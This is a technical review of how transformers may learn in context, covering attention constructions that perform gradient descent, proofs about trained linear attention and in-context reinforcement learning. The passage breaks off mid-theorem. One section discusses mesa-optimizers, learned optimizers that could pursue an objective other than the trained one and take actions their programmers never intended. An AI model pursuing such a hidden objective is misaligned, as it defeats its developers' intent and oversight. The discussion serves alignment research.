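# Transformers that learn inside the forward pass: in-context gradient descent and learned reinforcement learning algorithms

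## Learning from the prompt and the idea of a learned optimizer

In-context learning occurs when a neural network gets better at a task because of material in its input, while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. In ordinary training, or in-weights learning, an algorithm changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. Using a language model normally doesn't change its weights, yet the model often gives better answers when the prompt includes a few worked examples. So the computation between prompt and answer must produce some of the improvement that would otherwise require changing the weights. One proposed explanation is that training a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can produce a second learning algorithm that runs inside the trained network.

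The effect became widely known through GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept the weights fixed and tested the model with no demonstrations of a task, with one, and with as many as its input would hold, typically 10 to 100. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, was 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many.

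A model could also get these scores without learning a new task from the prompt. If it saw thousands of quiz questions in training, it may need the demonstrations only to identify which kind of text to continue. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognizes patterns from its training data. The two are hard to separate in ordinary language because nobody can list every task that a large body of text contains. Much of the later research therefore uses small artificial tasks, especially linear regression, where the experimenter chooses every training task and can calculate the best possible answer.

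### What a transformer does to a sequence

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens. In text these are words or pieces of words, but a token can also represent a pair of numbers or a move in a game. The network turns each token into a vector (512 numbers in the original base model) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer adds its output to its input through a residual connection, and researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream.

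A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. Three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position, which gives a score for each pair. It divides the scores by the square root of the key's length and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one: scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and keys of length $d_k$, the formula is

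$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel; the original model had eight per layer. In a network that predicts the next token, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so that no prediction can use the token being predicted.

The second part of the layer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. It multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by another matrix. Because the MLP processes each position separately, only attention can carry information from a worked example to a later question. Attention's learned matrices are the same for every input, but the attention weights depend on the input, so a network with frozen weights can compute differently after different examples. Theorists often drop the softmax to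 make the mathematics tractable. This gives linear self-attention, whose output for a query $q$ is the sum $\sum_j v_j\,(k_j^\top q)$ over keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$.

### Linear regression and gradient descent

In linear regression a learner receives $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is a list of numbers and $y_i$ a single number, and must predict $y$ for a new $x$. It predicts $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of the inputs, and its job is to find good coefficients $w$. The usual measure of error is the squared-error loss, which von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, write (here for a single output) as

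$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w^\top x_i-y_i)^2 .$$

Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small corrections. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step moves the coefficients the opposite way by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ controls:

$$w \leftarrow w-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w^\top x_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

The coefficient 2 perfectly fits two examples with one input each, $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$. Starting from $w=0$ with $\eta=0.1$, the first step gives 0.5 and the second 0.875, and each step closes a quarter of the remaining gap. A learning rate of 0.4 would have reached 2 in one step. With many inputs per example, usually no single rate can do this, because the loss is steep along some directions and shallow along others, and a rate that is safe for the steep directions is slow for the rest. Preconditioning evens out these differences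 by rescaling the step according to the shape of the data.

Regression also has solutions that need no small steps. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs and $y$ the list of targets. Least squares picks the coefficients with the lowest loss, and if the examples are numerous and varied enough to determine them, they are

$$\hat w=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ on large coefficients to the sum of squared errors, which changes the formula to

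$$\hat w_\lambda=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. On the two examples above, least squares gives exactly 2, and ridge regression with $\lambda=1$ gives about 1.67. The penalty looks like a handicap here, but it protects against noise. If the true coefficients come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and the targets carry Gaussian noise, ridge regression makes the smallest squared error on average, provided that $\lambda$ equals the noise variance divided by the variance of the coefficients. An experimenter who sets both variances therefore knows what an ideal learner would predict from any set of examples.

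### Learning by trial and error

In regression, every example comes with the right answer, but in reinforcement learning an agent has to find out for itself what works. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward, often with later rewards counted for less. An agent that always repeats the best action it has found may never discover a better one, so it also needs exploration, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know and usually giving up some reward to do so.

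Unlike standard methods, in-context reinforcement learning improves the policy without changing the network's weights. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that takes as input both the current state and a context, such as the agent's own earlier states, actions and rewards, which can span several episodes. If the network has learned to learn, its return rises as this history grows. One way to train such a network is algorithm distillation, in which a transformer learns to predict the actions in records of other agents' training.

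### Learning on two time scales

Both kinds of in-context learner come from meta-training, which means training a network on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. For regression, the experimenter draws random coefficients, generates examples from them, gives the network the examples and an unanswered input, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error of its prediction. The experimenter then repeats this with new coefficients. The collection from which the tasks are drawn is called the task distribution. Von Oswald and colleagues generated new tasks at every training step, so no task was repeated and their networks could gain nothing by memorizing one task's coefficients. Training changes the weights slowly, over thousands of tasks, while the trained network adapts to each task quickly, within a single forward pass (one run of the computation from input to output). *From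 Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of compositionality in language and neural networks, points out that this fast adaptation, the inner loop, can have a different learning rate, update rule and built-in biases from the algorithm that trained the weights.

The idea is older than the transformer. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. At each step the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one, because it could have simply copied the current answer. Ordinary recurrent designs failed, but a long short-term memory network, which has dedicated memory cells, succeeded. Once trained, it could approximate any function from a family of quadratics in two variables after seeing 35 examples, with its weights fixed.

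Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, also examined what such networks kept in memory. A network trained on the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs represented each function as a binary code across four neurons. Another, trained on a continuous family of functions with three parameters, stored three continuous values. The first network seems to have identified which of the sixteen functions it was given, while the second, which had no finite list to choose from, presumably had to estimate the function. Moeini and colleagues report a similar suspicion that early in-context reinforcement learners matched a new task to the nearest training task and acted accordingly, which would explain why they did well only on tasks close to their training tasks.

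A second line of work, on fast weights, turned out to be nearly the same thing as attention. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber described a slow network that learns by gradient descent to set the weights of a fast one. At each step it adds to the fast weight matrix the outer product of two vectors (the table of all products of their entries). Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that attention without the softmax does precisely this, because

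$$\sum_j v_j\,(k_j^\top q)=\Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big)\,q .$$

The bracket on the right is a weight matrix that the network builds from its input and applies to the query. In this simplified form, a transformer with frozen weights therefore also contains weights that change with every token. Von Oswald and colleagues build on this equivalence by choosing attention weights that carry out a step of gradient descent.

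### The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies or similar things for elements that score high on an objective function "that is explicitly represented within the system". It calls the inner algorithm a mesa-optimizer, meaning "a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer". The training procedure that finds it, usually some form of gradient descent, is the base optimizer. The base optimizer selects by the base objective, such as low prediction error, and the mesa-optimizer selects by its own mesa-objective.

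On this definition, behaviour alone never makes something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because only its human designer did any searching. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously hard to define and that the paper's definition is mechanistic. Critics have since disputed what internal search would mean in a neural network.

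Hubinger and colleagues were concerned about safety. Training might unintentionally produce a powerful optimizer, which might take extreme actions that its programmers never intended. Programmers don't write the mesa-objective themselves. Training keeps whatever objective did well on the training tasks, and more than one can do equally well there. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. In mazes with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors, or it might navigate just as competently to the red objects. They call the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective "inner alignment".

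All this matters in practice only if ordinary training can arrive at such an algorithm, and the paper gives arguments on both sides. Gradient descent moves by small local improvements. If half an optimization algorithm is no better than none, there may be no path of steady improvement that leads to a whole one. Diversity of tasks pulls the other way. Suppose that training has a total budget $P$ of optimization power and that the environment comes in $N$ variants, each of which needs a different policy. An inner optimizer that contributes $x$ at run time costs $f(x)$ of the budget to find, and training spreads the rest over all the variants, so each one benefits from

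$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x .$$

An inner optimizer is worth learning once $x$ exceeds $f(x)/N$, a threshold that falls as the number of task variants grows. "Risks from Learned Optimization" reasonably describes this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, but the model does lead to a testable prediction that varied training tasks should favour networks that work out the solution at run time. The paper expects mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and names meta-learning research as the closest existing case.

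### Three claims to keep apart

Researchers have since used the word "mesa-optimizer" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a network's outputs match those of an optimizer. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) offers evidence of this kind by showing that GPT-3 did about as well as Bayesian linear regression, a close relative of ridge regression, on regression problems in its prompt. Such a match is only weak evidence about the method the network uses. In the two-example problem above, two steps of gradient descent gave the coefficient 0.875. Ridge regression with a penalty of about 6.43 gives the same coefficient, and therefore the same prediction for every new input, without taking any steps. Other data would distinguish these two procedures, but other procedures would still match the results of any finite set of tests.

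A stronger claim is that the network's internal steps match an optimizer's, so that successive layers hold what successive updates would produce. Supporting this claim requires evidence from the weights or the activations (the intermediate values of the computation). Akyürek and colleagues (2023) constructed weights that implement gradient descent and found that trained transformers performed similarly to models fitted by it. Von Oswald and colleagues, working in parallel, noted that it remained unclear whether training finds those weights. They use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a transformer that fits a model by gradient descent during its forward pass. It is a further question whether a fixed series of such updates is also a search over an explicitly represented objective, as the 2019 definition requires.

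The safety concern rests on the claim that the network pursues an objective that could differ from the one it was trained on. Behaviour is a poor guide to that objective too. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective, which a system internally pursues, from the behavioural objective, which it appears to optimize. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, though it optimizes nothing. Evidence would have to come from cases where the two objectives recommend different actions, such as a maze with blue doors for a system trained to reach red ones, and from signs that the network computes with the wrong objective. Regression provides very little such evidence. An inner learner reduces squared error on the examples in its prompt, while training rewards low error on the unanswered input. These goals differ slightly, and with noisy data the learner can fit the examples too closely.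 But overfitting is a statistical fault, and a transformer could run textbook gradient descent on every prompt without giving any reason to expect it to pursue red objects instead of doors.

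## Weight constructions that make attention perform gradient descent

One way to test whether a transformer could run gradient descent during a forward pass is to choose its weights by hand. If some choice makes a layer's output equal to one gradient step, the architecture can run gradient descent. But gradient descent changes coefficients, and a regression prompt contains only inputs and targets, so the network has no obvious place to store the coefficients. Von Oswald and colleagues change the targets instead.

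### Changing the targets instead of the coefficients

Let $W$ be the coefficients, written as a matrix so that a target can have several entries. One step of gradient descent on the squared-error loss changes them by

$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top .$$

After the step, the error on example $i$ is

$$(W+\Delta W)x_i-y_i \;=\; Wx_i-(y_i-\Delta W x_i).$$

The left side updates the coefficients, while the right side keeps them fixed and subtracts $\Delta W x_i$ from the target. The two errors are equal, so the losses are too. A learner can therefore keep $W$ fixed if it subtracts from each target what the step would have added to the prediction. If $W$ starts at zero, each target shrinks towards zero as learning goes on, leaving the part not yet predicted.

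The same subtraction gives the prediction for a new input $x_*$. The entry where its target would go starts as $-Wx_*$, and the subtraction turns it into $-(W+\Delta W)x_*$, the new prediction with its sign reversed. The rewriting is exact only because the prediction is linear in the coefficients.

### The attention head

Von Oswald and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that one head of linear self-attention can make this change to every token at once. Each token $e_j=(x_j,y_j)$ holds an input and its target together. The head updates it by

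$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_V e_i)\,(W_K e_i)^\top (W_Q e_j),$$

where $P$ is a projection matrix that multiplies the head's output. The following matrices do the work:

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix} I_x & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I_y\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}\,I .$$

Here $I_x$ and $I_y$ are identity matrices the size of an input and a target, and $W_0$ holds the starting coefficients. The key and query matrices keep the input and discard the target, so the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top x_j$. The value matrix replaces the input with zero and the target with the error $W_0x_i-y_i$. Summing the values weighted by these scores and multiplying by $\eta/N$ gives a change of $-\Delta W x_j$ to token $j$'s target and no change to its input.

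Many other matrices would work equally well, because only the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect the output. For example, doubling the first product and halving the second leaves the output unchanged. The learning rate is part of the weights, so training can tune it to the task distribution. Because $P$ also contains $N$, the head takes the intended step only for prompts with exactly $N$ examples. Twice as many examples would roughly double the sum, and therefore the effective learning rate.

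### A worked example

Take the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ again, a starting weight of 0, a learning rate of 0.2 and a query at $x=3$, where the right answer is 6. The first gradient is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0-2)\cdot 1+(0-4)\cdot 2\big]=-5,$$

so the weight moves from 0 to 1. The attention head gets there by another route. Its values are $-2$ and $-4$, its keys are 1 and 2, and the query is 3. The sum of value times key times query is $-6-24=-30$, which $P=0.1$ scales to $-3$. The query's target entry goes from 0 to $-3$, and the prediction is 3. In the same layer the targets 2 and 4 fall to 1 and 2, and a second layer with the same matrices can start from those.

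| Layers applied | Weight in gradient descent | Target at $x=1$ | Target at $x=2$ | Query entry at $x=3$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 |

No token ever contains the weight in the second column, but an observer who knew the construction could calculate that weight from how far the targets had moved.

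Each step halves the remaining distance, so the prediction never quite reaches 6. Preconditioning removes this delay by dividing the gradient by the mean squared input, which is $(1^2+2^2)/2=2.5$. The first gradient becomes $-5/2.5=-2$, and a single step with a learning rate of 1 takes the weight from 0 to 2. With several inputs per example, the matrix $X^\top X/N$ replaces the mean square, and multiplying the first gradient by the inverse of this matrix reproduces the least-squares formula.

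A linear head can do part of this. If $W_K^\top W_Q$ contains some matrix $A$ in place of the identity, the score becomes $x_i^\top A x_j$ and the head takes a preconditioned step. But $A$ is part of the frozen weights, so it can be suited to the typical prompt but can't adapt to each one. The value 2.5 comes from this prompt, and a prompt with larger inputs would need a larger value.

### More layers, learned features and separate tokens

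The second layer's value matrix receives the reduced targets $y_i-\Delta Wx_i$ and computes $W_0x_i-(y_i-\Delta Wx_i)$, which is the error after one step of gradient descent. Stacking $K$ layers therefore performs $K$ steps, either with the same matrices repeated or with a separate learning rate in each layer.

The sum must run over only the in-context examples, excluding the query token. Von Oswald and colleagues note that this restriction can be dropped if the starting weight is zero. That is correct for the first layer, because the query's value is then also zero. But in the second layer of the worked example, the query entry is $-3$ and its value is 3. Including it would change the sum of value times key from $-5$ to $4$, and the prediction would fall from 3 to 1.8 instead of rising to 4.5. A stack of layers with these exact matrices therefore still needs a mask over the query.

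More layers also allow some preconditioning that depends on the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues add an identity block to the value matrix and a factor $-\gamma$ to the projection, so that the same head that updates the targets also changes every input:

$$x_j\leftarrow (I-\gamma XX^\top)\,x_j ,$$

with the inputs here as the columns of $X$. They call the combination GD++. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature $\lambda$ (an eigenvalue of $XX^\top$), the next layer meets curvature $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. Suppose that the curvatures are 10 and 1 and that $\gamma=0.05$. They become 2.5 and about 0.9, the ratio between them falls from 10 to less than 3, and one learning rate now serves both directions reasonably well.

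All of this fits straight lines and planes. Proposition 2 puts an MLP before the attention head to get past that limit. If the MLP turns each input $x$ into features $m(x)$, the head takes a gradient step on

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W m(x_i)-y_i\rVert^2 .$$

The examples $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ come from the function $|x|$. If the model is a line through the origin with initial slope zero, the two examples' gradients cancel and the slope stays at zero. An MLP can compute $|x|$ exactly, and with that feature a single step at learning rate 1 finds the right coefficient. Starting from zero, one step predicts a sum of the targets in which each $y_i$ is weighted in proportion to $m(x_i)^\top m(x_*)$, the similarity between its features and those of the query, which statisticians call a kernel. Ordinary training fixes the features in the weights, so they don't adapt to the prompt, and in-context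 learning only fits a linear model on top of them.

Proposition 1 also assumes that each token already contains an input and its target. In a more natural sequence they alternate, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. Proposition 3 adds an earlier attention layer that joins them, a step known as token binding. Each token carries a code for its position. The query matrix shifts this code by one place and the key matrix leaves it unchanged, so an input's query matches only the token after it. The value then overwrites the input's position code with the target from that next token, which produces the pair $(x_j,y_j)$. If the network masks later positions, each input must instead be copied to the target that follows it.

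These constructions depend partly on a convenient input format. Hagiwara (2025), in *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning*, points out that linear attention always multiplies three matrices made from the input, even where an algorithm needs a product of only two. A designer can get the shorter product by placing an identity matrix in the prompt, but no realistic prompt would contain one. Hagiwara instead makes a small change to attention, adding constant bias matrices to the queries, keys and values, and then builds gradient descent for ridge regression from a plainer input.

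### Writing the coefficients into the network

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, took a more literal approach by giving the network a place to store its coefficients. They first proved that a single transformer layer can carry out any one of four operations: copying entries from one position to another, multiplying two matrices, dividing by a number, and applying a linear map and adding a constant. They then wrote learning algorithms as chains of these operations.

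Their gradient step uses one example and takes nine operations. The network copies $x_1$ to the position of $y_1$, computes $w^\top x_1$, subtracts $y_1$, and multiplies the error by $x_1$. It then writes the starting $w$, includes the ridge penalty in the gradient, and computes the new coefficients $w'$. Finally, it copies $w'$ to the query's position and multiplies it by the query's input. For inputs of $d$ numbers, the length of the vectors must be proportional to $d$, but the number of layers per step does not depend on $d$. One pass through $n$ examples takes a number of layers proportional to $n$.

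Multiplication is the awkward part, because a standard transformer has no component that multiplies two entries of the same vector. Akyürek and colleagues get it from the curvature of the GeLU, a smooth function that many MLPs use in place of cutting off negative numbers:

$$xy\approx\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\big(\text{GeLU}(x+y)-\text{GeLU}(x)-\text{GeLU}(y)\big).$$

For $x=0.1$ and $y=0.2$, the right side is about 0.0195, and the true product is 0.02. The approximation holds for small numbers, so the network has to scale its entries down and then back up afterwards.

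The same operations can also build an algorithm that isn't gradient descent. The ridge formula requires the inverse of $X^\top X+\lambda I$. The Sherman–Morrison identity updates this inverse, here called $M$, when an example with input $x$ arrives:

$$M\leftarrow M-\frac{(Mx)(Mx)^\top}{1+x^\top Mx}.$$

On the two examples above with $\lambda=1$, the inverse goes from 1 to 1/2 to 1/6, and the coefficient goes from 0 to 1 to 1.67, the ridge solution. Each example needs only one update and no learning rate, and the answer is exact apart from small arithmetic errors. The vectors must hold a $d\times d$ matrix, so their length must grow with $d^2$.

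### A catalogue of algorithms, and choosing among them

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, also store the coefficients, but need only one attention layer per gradient step. Every token carries a copy of the current estimate $\hat w$. The score between a token and example $i$ is computed from $\hat w^\top x_i$ and $y_i$, and the value is $x_i$, so the weighted sum of values has the form of a gradient. Von Oswald and colleagues' head instead puts the error in the value and compares two inputs in the score. Putting the error in the score allows losses other than squared error, because the attention function can transform the error nonlinearly. Bai and colleagues replace the softmax with a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and divide by the number of tokens. Sums of ReLUs can reproduce the derivative of the squared error exactly and approximate the derivatives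 of many other losses.

In their central theorem, Bai and colleagues prove that $L+1$ layers can approximate $L$ steps of gradient descent on any convex loss that meets some smoothness conditions, with the last layer computing the prediction. The small errors from each layer accumulate only linearly in $L$. For non-convex losses the errors can grow exponentially, but Bai and colleagues still give a $2L$-layer construction that approximates $L$ steps of gradient descent on a small neural network.

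This result gives constructions for several standard methods. Ridge regression uses at most three heads per layer. Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label, uses a number of heads that grows roughly with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for an allowed error $\varepsilon$. Lasso, a form of regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, uses two heads, and the MLPs shrink the coefficients after each step.

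Bai and colleagues describe the depths as mild, and for ridge regression the number of layers does grow only with the logarithm of the precision. It also grows in proportion to the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest:

$$L=\lceil 2\kappa\log(B_xB_w/2\varepsilon)\rceil+1 ,$$

where $B_x$ and $B_w$ limit the size of the inputs and coefficients. With $\kappa=10$ and an allowed error of a thousandth of the largest prediction, that comes to 140 layers. The formula gives a depth that suffices, and a cleverer construction may need far less, but plain gradient descent is an expensive way to get a precise answer from a fixed stack of layers.

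Bai and colleagues also construct transformers that choose which method to use. One network splits the examples in the prompt into a training part and a validation part, runs $K$ algorithms in parallel on the training part, and uses three more layers to combine those with nearly the lowest validation error. If the algorithms are ridge regressions with different penalties, a single set of weights can handle prompts with different amounts of noise. The network's average error approaches that of the ideal Bayesian predictor as prompts get longer, though the guaranteed bound on the gap shrinks only as the cube root of $(\log K)/N$. Another network chooses a method before fitting a model. One attention layer with six heads measures how many labels are 0 or 1, and later layers give the answer of logistic regression if all of them are and, with high probability, that of least squares if the labels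 are continuous.

These networks select an algorithm without any change to their weights or any instruction in the prompt, but the designer has already built every candidate algorithm and the rule for choosing among them into the weights.

### What softmax changes

Linear attention can give an example a negative weight, and it doubles the weight when the score doubles. Softmax does neither. When the scores $s_i$ are small, the softmax weight of example $i$ is roughly

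$$\frac{1}{N}\,(1+s_i-\bar s),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score. The gradient step needs only $s_i$. The constant 1 adds the plain average of the values to every prediction, whatever the query. Von Oswald and colleagues remove it with a second head that has scores of opposite sign. Subtracting one head's output from the other's cancels the constant and keeps the part that depends on $s_i$.

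Their derivation treats the softmax's denominator as a common factor of both heads, so the term $\bar s$ doesn't appear. Leaving it out causes no error if the inputs average zero. In the worked example they average 1.5, and including the term changes the sum of value times key from $-10$ to $-1$, so the two heads would make a tenth of the intended correction. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) includes the average score in its calculation and outlines a closer approximation of a linear attention layer. This construction uses two softmax layers, the first of which weights all tokens equally, followed by feed-forward layers whose number grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length.

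Softmax is good at copying, however, because multiplying the attention scores by a large number puts nearly all the weight on one token. Akyürek and colleagues keep the softmax in their construction to select positions and use the MLPs for arithmetic.

For classification, softmax may be an advantage. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) shows that linear attention can take one gradient step on the usual classification loss if the coefficients start at zero, because every class then has the same predicted probability and the errors depend only on the labels. This is no longer true after the first step. The paper also constructs softmax attention that performs kernel gradient descent with a learning rate that adapts to the data. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) constructs softmax layers that each take a gradient step divided by the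 current loss. An exponential loss illustrates why softmax suits this step. If example $i$ contributes $e^{-y_i\theta^\top x_i}$ to the loss, with labels of $+1$ and $-1$, dividing the gradient by the loss turns these exponentials into softmax weights.

### Existence and discovery

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but it is not evidence that training finds them. Akyürek and colleagues note that their proofs show how much capacity is enough "to implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm. Experiments are needed to test whether trained weights match the constructed ones. Researchers have since constructed similar weights for next-token prediction and for estimating future reward, with the same limitation.

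Bai and colleagues come closest to connecting the constructions to trained networks. They prove that if training finds the weights with the lowest loss on enough sample tasks, the network will predict new tasks nearly as well as their construction does. But gradient descent on a deep network isn't guaranteed to find those weights. The theorem also covers only the quality of the predictions, so a network could match the construction's error while computing in some other way.

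Transformers can implement gradient descent, Sherman–Morrison updates, Lasso and a procedure for choosing between methods, so a construction for any one of them is hardly evidence that a trained transformer uses it. Simplicity is a better argument for gradient descent. Training seems more likely to produce one head with four sparse matrices than a chain of nine operations, and von Oswald and colleagues present their construction partly on those grounds.

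However, a single linear head has few other ways to predict well. Suppose that the true coefficients are as likely to be negative as positive and that the query's target entry starts at zero. Then the only terms the head can compute that help predict the answer are those built from $\sum_i y_ix_i$. This sum is, up to scale, the first gradient step from zero, and the head can only multiply it by a fixed matrix. A trained one-layer network that predicts well would therefore have to resemble gradient descent, with or without preconditioning. The resemblance is informative only in networks with enough layers to do something else.

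## Proofs about which algorithm training converges to

Theorems from 2023 onwards establish an exact correspondence between a trained one-layer network and gradient descent. Some give the weights that minimize the training loss, and others prove that training reaches those weights from a given starting point. The second kind is harder to prove because even one linear attention layer multiplies some of its weights by others, so its loss isn't convex and training could get stuck.

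### The best weights for one layer

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, study one layer of linear attention on regression without noise. The inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Lambda$, which holds the average product of each pair of input entries. The coefficients come from a standard Gaussian, and every prompt has $N$ examples. Ahn and colleagues prove that no weights give a lower loss than those that make the prediction

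$$\hat y=x_*^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_ix_i\Big),\qquad \Gamma=\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\,I ,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the total variance of the inputs. This is one step of preconditioned gradient descent from zero.

For long prompts $\Gamma$ is close to $\Lambda$, but for short ones the step is more cautious. The case of a single input shows why. Let $m$ be the mean squared input in a prompt and $a$ the fixed number that the layer uses as its preconditioner. The layer then estimates the coefficient $w$ as $amw$. The average of $(1-am)^2$ is lowest at

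$$a=\frac{\mathbb E[m]}{\mathbb E[m^2]}=\frac{1}{\lambda(1+2/N)} ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance of the input. With a variance of 2.5 and two examples per prompt, $a$ is 0.2. That is the learning rate that took the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ halfway to the right coefficient in one step. A rate of 0.4 would have solved that prompt exactly, but would overshoot on prompts that happen to contain larger inputs.

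With several inputs, the term $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)/N$ works much like a ridge penalty. If the inputs vary along two directions with variances 10 and 1, and $N=20$, the layer recovers on average about 90% of the coefficient along the first direction and about 63% along the second. If all directions have the same variance, $\Gamma$ is a multiple of the identity and the step is plain gradient descent.

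Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, reach the plain step by a different route, for noisy targets and standard Gaussian inputs. They rewrite the training loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the coefficients that the layer implicitly uses and those of ridge regression, the ideal predictor here. Training therefore rewards the layer for imitating ridge regression. The layer can't do this perfectly, because ridge regression needs the inverse of $X^\top X+\sigma^2I$ (with $\sigma^2$ the noise variance) and the layer can only add and multiply. Mahankali and colleagues prove that every set of weights with the lowest loss predicts $\eta\sum_i y_ix_i^\top x_*$, with

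$$\eta=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\hat w^\top X^\top y\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\lVert X^\top y\rVert^2\big]} ,$$

where $\hat w$ is the ridge solution. This is the ordinary least-squares formula for the multiple of $X^\top y$ that comes closest to $\hat w$ on average. So one gradient step is the best available approximation to a different algorithm.

The same paper has a result that I would expect to surprise anyone who thinks the layer picks its algorithm to suit the task.

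When the targets come from a nonlinear function, such as a deep neural network with random Gaussian weights, the best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression problem. Mahankali and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, which can't use the extra structure. The theorem is therefore better evidence about what a linear head can express than about the merits of gradient descent.

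### Several layers

For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues first restrict the weights. In each layer they allow only the entries that produce a preconditioned step,

$$w\leftarrow w-A_\ell\nabla L(w) ,$$

so that training can choose the matrix $A_\ell$ for layer $\ell$ and nothing else. The restriction guarantees a gradient method, and the theorems concern which one. For two layers, standard Gaussian data and symmetric matrices, Ahn and colleagues prove that some diagonal $A_1$ and $A_2$ give the lowest loss. The network then has a separate step size for each coordinate, which training suits to the task distribution and which stays the same for every prompt.

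The results are weaker for networks with more layers. If the inputs have covariance $\Lambda$ and the coefficients have covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$, the loss has a critical point at which every layer preconditions with a multiple of $\Lambda^{-1}$. The gradient is zero at a critical point, but the loss may be lower elsewhere. Mahankali and colleagues add that the proof finds weights of this form with arbitrarily small gradients, which is slightly weaker than finding a gradient of exactly zero. Under a looser restriction, Ahn and colleagues find a critical point that corresponds to a generalized form of GD++, the method that also reshapes the inputs between steps. Their three-layer networks converged to the predicted structure in training, with a loss near zero, so they suggest that these critical points may be the best solutions, though none of these papers proves it.

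### Whether training gets there

In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) prove that training a single layer can reach the optimum. They use the same data as Ahn and colleagues and train with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for infinitely small steps, on a loss averaged over infinitely many prompts. They also merge the key and query matrices into one. Only two parts of the weights then matter: a number $u$, which multiplies the targets, and a matrix $U$, which compares the inputs.

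At the start, $u=\sigma$ and $U=\sigma\Theta\Theta^\top$, where $\Theta\Theta^\top$ has norm 1, and all other weights are zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that if

$$\sigma^2\,\lVert\Gamma\rVert\,\sqrt d<2 ,$$

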